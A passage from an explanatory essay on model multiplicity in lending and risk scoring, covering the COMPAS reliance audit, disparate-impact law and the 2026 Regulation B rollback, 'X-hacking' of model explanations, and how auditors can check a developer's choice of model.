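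Now suppose savings give the right prediction for only 70% of borrowers. The postcode rule still has an error of 10%, but the error rises to 20% for the two mixed rules and 30% for the savings rule. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only the postcode rule remains in the set, so the range is 5 to 5 and every good model must use the postcode.

That conclusion depends on the tolerance and the available columns. With a tolerance of ten points, the mixed rules return to the set and the range becomes 2 to 5. A new column, such as bank transactions, might replace the postcode. An auditor who accepts the lender's claim that "we need this feature" therefore also accepts the lender's choice of tolerance and data.

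### An audit of a secret score

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, only to its violent reoffending scores for 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They therefore trained models to predict the COMPAS score, and studied every model in a flexible class whose loss was at most about 10% above that of a reference model.

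| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The reference model alone would suggest that race and sex hardly matter, since scrambling them raises its loss by 9%. The range gives a more cautious answer. Some good models don't use race or sex at all, but others could lose up to 56% from the scrambling. Even so, the good model that relies most on race and sex relies on them less than any good model relies on age, priors and the charge. (The confidence intervals overlap slightly.)

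To extend this result to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that their class contains at least one good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. They can't check this without access to COMPAS. In simulations, their intervals stayed reliable when the models were moderately wrong about the form of the relationship, but not when the models were badly wrong.

Even if the scores rely little on race, they can still treat racial groups differently. Police arrest some groups disproportionately often, especially for misdemeanours and drug offences, so prior convictions can act partly as a proxy for race. Scrambling the race column doesn't change the prior convictions, so it misses this indirect effect. Fisher and colleagues call priors "admissible" for their analysis, but acknowledge that the boundary between admissible and inadmissible variables is often unclear.

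### Room to choose a less discriminatory model

If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a developer can choose among them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe this choice as an opportunity that may also create a legal duty. Suppose the postcode rule rejects many more applicants from one ethnic group than the savings rule does. The lender can reduce the disparity without losing accuracy by using the savings rule, much as a developer could have picked the fairest of Feng and colleagues' ten CelebA models. Lenders can also favour models that rely on things people can change, so that a rejected applicant has a realistic way to succeed next time.

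The possible duty comes from the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but lead to worse outcomes for a legally protected group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases. The plaintiff first shows that the practice has a disparate impact. The employer may then reply that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal. The plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer could have found, without undue hardship, an alternative that serves the same goal with less disparate impact.

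Equally accurate models are natural candidates for that alternative. Black and colleagues conclude that a lender takes a legal risk if it doesn't adopt the least discriminatory of them. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a stronger reading of the law that scholars have since proposed. Under it, business necessity can't justify any particular model when many others predict equally well, so a company should search the Rashomon set before it is sued.

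Deleting a suspect column may not change a model's outcomes, so auditors still need to measure them. Black and colleagues cite an experiment with two credit models that made exactly the same predictions, although gender appeared in the explanation for one, and income and tax payments in the explanation for the other. A lender that switched from the first to the second would have a much more acceptable explanation but would still reject the same people. Black and colleagues therefore recommend that developers state the outcomes they want, such as a small racial disparity, and test for them directly.

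### Arbitrary choices

The freedom to choose among equally accurate models also makes decisions about individuals harder to justify. A rejected applicant can ask why the lender didn't use another one that would have approved the loan, and the lender can't answer that its model was the most accurate. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* treats such disagreement between models as grounds for contesting a decision, because the outcome depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

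Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. If the bureaus have similar information and predict about equally well, much of that difference probably comes from their choice of model. More sophisticated models won't necessarily reduce these differences, because they often gain accuracy by becoming more flexible, which also makes them more sensitive to random choices in training.

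Some disagreement between lenders is useful, however. If all lenders used one model, a person it wrongly rejected could not borrow anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions is a problem only when it shuts someone out everywhere in this way. Black and colleagues disagree, because US credit laws also aim to prevent careless decisions by a single lender.

Black and colleagues propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a list of requirements that a model must meet, with the reasons for each. Their example requires accuracy above 95%, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. Several models may still qualify, and they suggest different ways to handle this depending on the setting. A government agency, which has a special duty to be consistent, could use a majority vote. Private lenders could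 each draw one qualifying model at random, so that they don't all reject the same people. Unlike an unconsidered choice, a random draw can be justified, because someone has decided to use chance and can give the reasons.

### How long a company has to search

Sceptics object that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. A firm fixes a random training procedure in advance, trains one acceptable model after another, and keeps the one with the smallest measured difference in selection rates between groups. Let U_τ be the true disparity of the model it would deploy after τ attempts and Û_τ the disparity it measures. The firm may stop when

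$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U_\tau - U_{\tau+1} \mid \hat U_\tau\,] \le \frac{c}{b}$$

where c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If a model costs $1,000 to train and the firm values each percentage point at $50,000, it can stop once the expected gain from another model is below 0.02 points. Nobody knows the expected gain exactly, so Hays and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds with high probability, which the firm could show to a court.

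On public credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. So the search need not be endless, at least for simple retraining. But the firm itself chooses b, so a firm that puts little value on reducing disparities can stop almost immediately. Small gains can also add up: 0.02 points per model could amount to as much as two points over another hundred models. The guarantee covers only the chosen procedure, and Hays and colleagues acknowledge that other input features or a different kind of model might give much better results.

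Regulators' guidance has been inconsistent. Hays and colleagues note that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) stressed in 2020 that firms needn't accept materially greater costs for a less discriminatory alternative, but wrote in 2023 that some added cost doesn't rule out such an alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had also called on lenders to search for these alternatives.

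### The retreat from disparate impact in US lending law

For almost 50 years, Regulation B applied an "effects test" to lending. Under the old commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB reversed this position in an April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The new text, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

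The agency argues that the lending statute, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed tests based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. NCLC, a consumer advocacy organisation, replies that Congress modelled the statute on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted such tests. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

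These changes reduce the legal pressure most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and that the rule does not affect state laws. HUD has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act itself.

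The National Fair Housing Alliance is suing to overturn the CFPB's rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and an association of community developers. On the other side, the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing over a New Jersey rule that keeps the doctrine, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

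A lender that compares approval rates by race to pick a less discriminatory model has considered race, even if the model doesn't use it. But Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that when several models are equally accurate, none of them is the correct baseline, so a rejected applicant hasn't lost anything they were entitled to. That argument seems weaker if the lender gives up accuracy to reduce the racial disparity, because the more accurate model is then an obvious baseline.

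Where only intent counts, a set of models could still be useful evidence. For instance, records might show that a lender found an equally accurate model and rejected it because its disparity was much smaller.

### Presenting the most convenient explanation

Under the new rule, lenders must still tell applicants why they were rejected. They therefore have a reason to prefer models with presentable explanations, and anyone with many accurate models can show the one whose explanations look best. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could preserve a disparity by finding a model that reproduces it from harmless-looking features.

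Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, measured how often this is possible. They named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result. For each of 23 public datasets, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted its most important feature according to SHAP. They then checked whether more accurate models still ranked that feature among the top three. In about a third of the datasets, all the more accurate models they found did, while in roughly another third, nearly all of them ranked it lower.

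In the datasets where nearly every better model ranked a different feature first, the random forest's ranking was the unusual one, and an honest analyst would probably have reported a different top feature too. These datasets are therefore weaker evidence of a danger than they appear to be. The choice of model is more troubling when good models disagree. In data on heart disease, some models more accurate than the forest showed risk falling with height, while others showed it rising or found no clear trend. An author could publish any of these results and leave out the rest.

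Sharma and colleagues searched for models that would change the explanation for the four most important features in each dataset, 92 in all, and for 20 of them found none that was accurate enough. Redundancy among features makes such changes possible. In simulated data, they could reverse a feature's apparent effect when other features carried the same information, but not when its information was unique. If all the features were independent, changing the explanation would always change the accuracy. Redundancy also widens model class reliance, so an auditor who finds a wide range knows that the developer had a choice of models. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has exploited this in practice.

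How much a convenient choice misleads depends on the claim made about it. If the lender in the example deploys the savings rule, postcodes don't affect its decisions, whatever its motive for choosing that rule. The explanation is misleading if the lender shows the auditor the savings rule but uses the postcode rule to make decisions, or if the lender concludes that postcodes don't predict default.

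### What an outside auditor could verify

Testing on held-out data is the easiest safeguard to verify. An auditor can gather cases that the developer has never seen, submit them to the deployed model and compare the results with what the developer reported. This requires neither the code nor the training data, and it exposes models that only looked good by luck. Suppose a firm trains 60 models, all with a true approval gap of five percentage points, and measures each gap with an independent error of about one point. The lowest measured gap will be about 2.7 points, and on new data it will return to about five. (Models tested on the same people share part of their error, so the real effect would be smaller.)

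But an ordinary held-out test can't detect a convenient explanation, because every model in the Rashomon set should pass the test. To tell the savings rule from the postcode rule, the auditor has to look at the 18% of borrowers for whom the two rules make opposite predictions.

Reporting the whole set along with the chosen model addresses the problem more directly, but an auditor can't always verify such a report. If someone claims that a better alternative exists, they can supply the model and the auditor can measure its accuracy and disparity, but checking that none exists requires the complete set. Finding the complete set is feasible for small decision trees, and Fisher and colleagues can bound the range of reliance for linear models and some more flexible ones. They leave the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. A sample of retrained networks may show too narrow a range,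 and a lender could omit unfavorable networks without disclosing it.

An auditor with access to the raw data doesn't have to rely on the lender's sample. Sharma and colleagues suggest that auditors train many models of their own and see where the reported explanation falls among them. If only two of 200 comparable models give postcodes as little importance as the lender's model does, the lender should explain why. The lender may have had good reasons for an unusual design, and the auditor's models may not be the ones a specialist would build, so the result doesn't prove manipulation. Investigators who want to find a less discriminatory model face a harder task, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) identifies the lack of efficient search methods as a serious obstacle. Publishing the complete set of models would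 help them but could expose the training data, so confidential access is the better option.

Fixing the selection rule before anyone has seen the explanations does the most to prevent developers from choosing a model because its explanation suits them. The rule has to be specific, since "We will choose an accurate and fair model" would leave them as free as before. Sharma and colleagues think registered analysis plans could help if they cover the whole range of models and settings that the software may try.

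An auditor cannot tell from reading such a rule whether the developer followed it. A dated document proves that the rule existed on that day, but the developer may already have trained many models and written the rule to fit the favourite. The stopping certificate from Hays and colleagues has the same weakness, since it assumes that the firm fixed its procedure beforehand and reports every model it trained. An auditor could largely solve this problem by obtaining a copy of the rule before the data become available, supplying the random seeds, and rerunning the selection. This takes little enough computation to be routine for a small credit model, but it may take too much for a large neural network. The auditor would then have to rely mainly on tests of the deployed model with fresh data.
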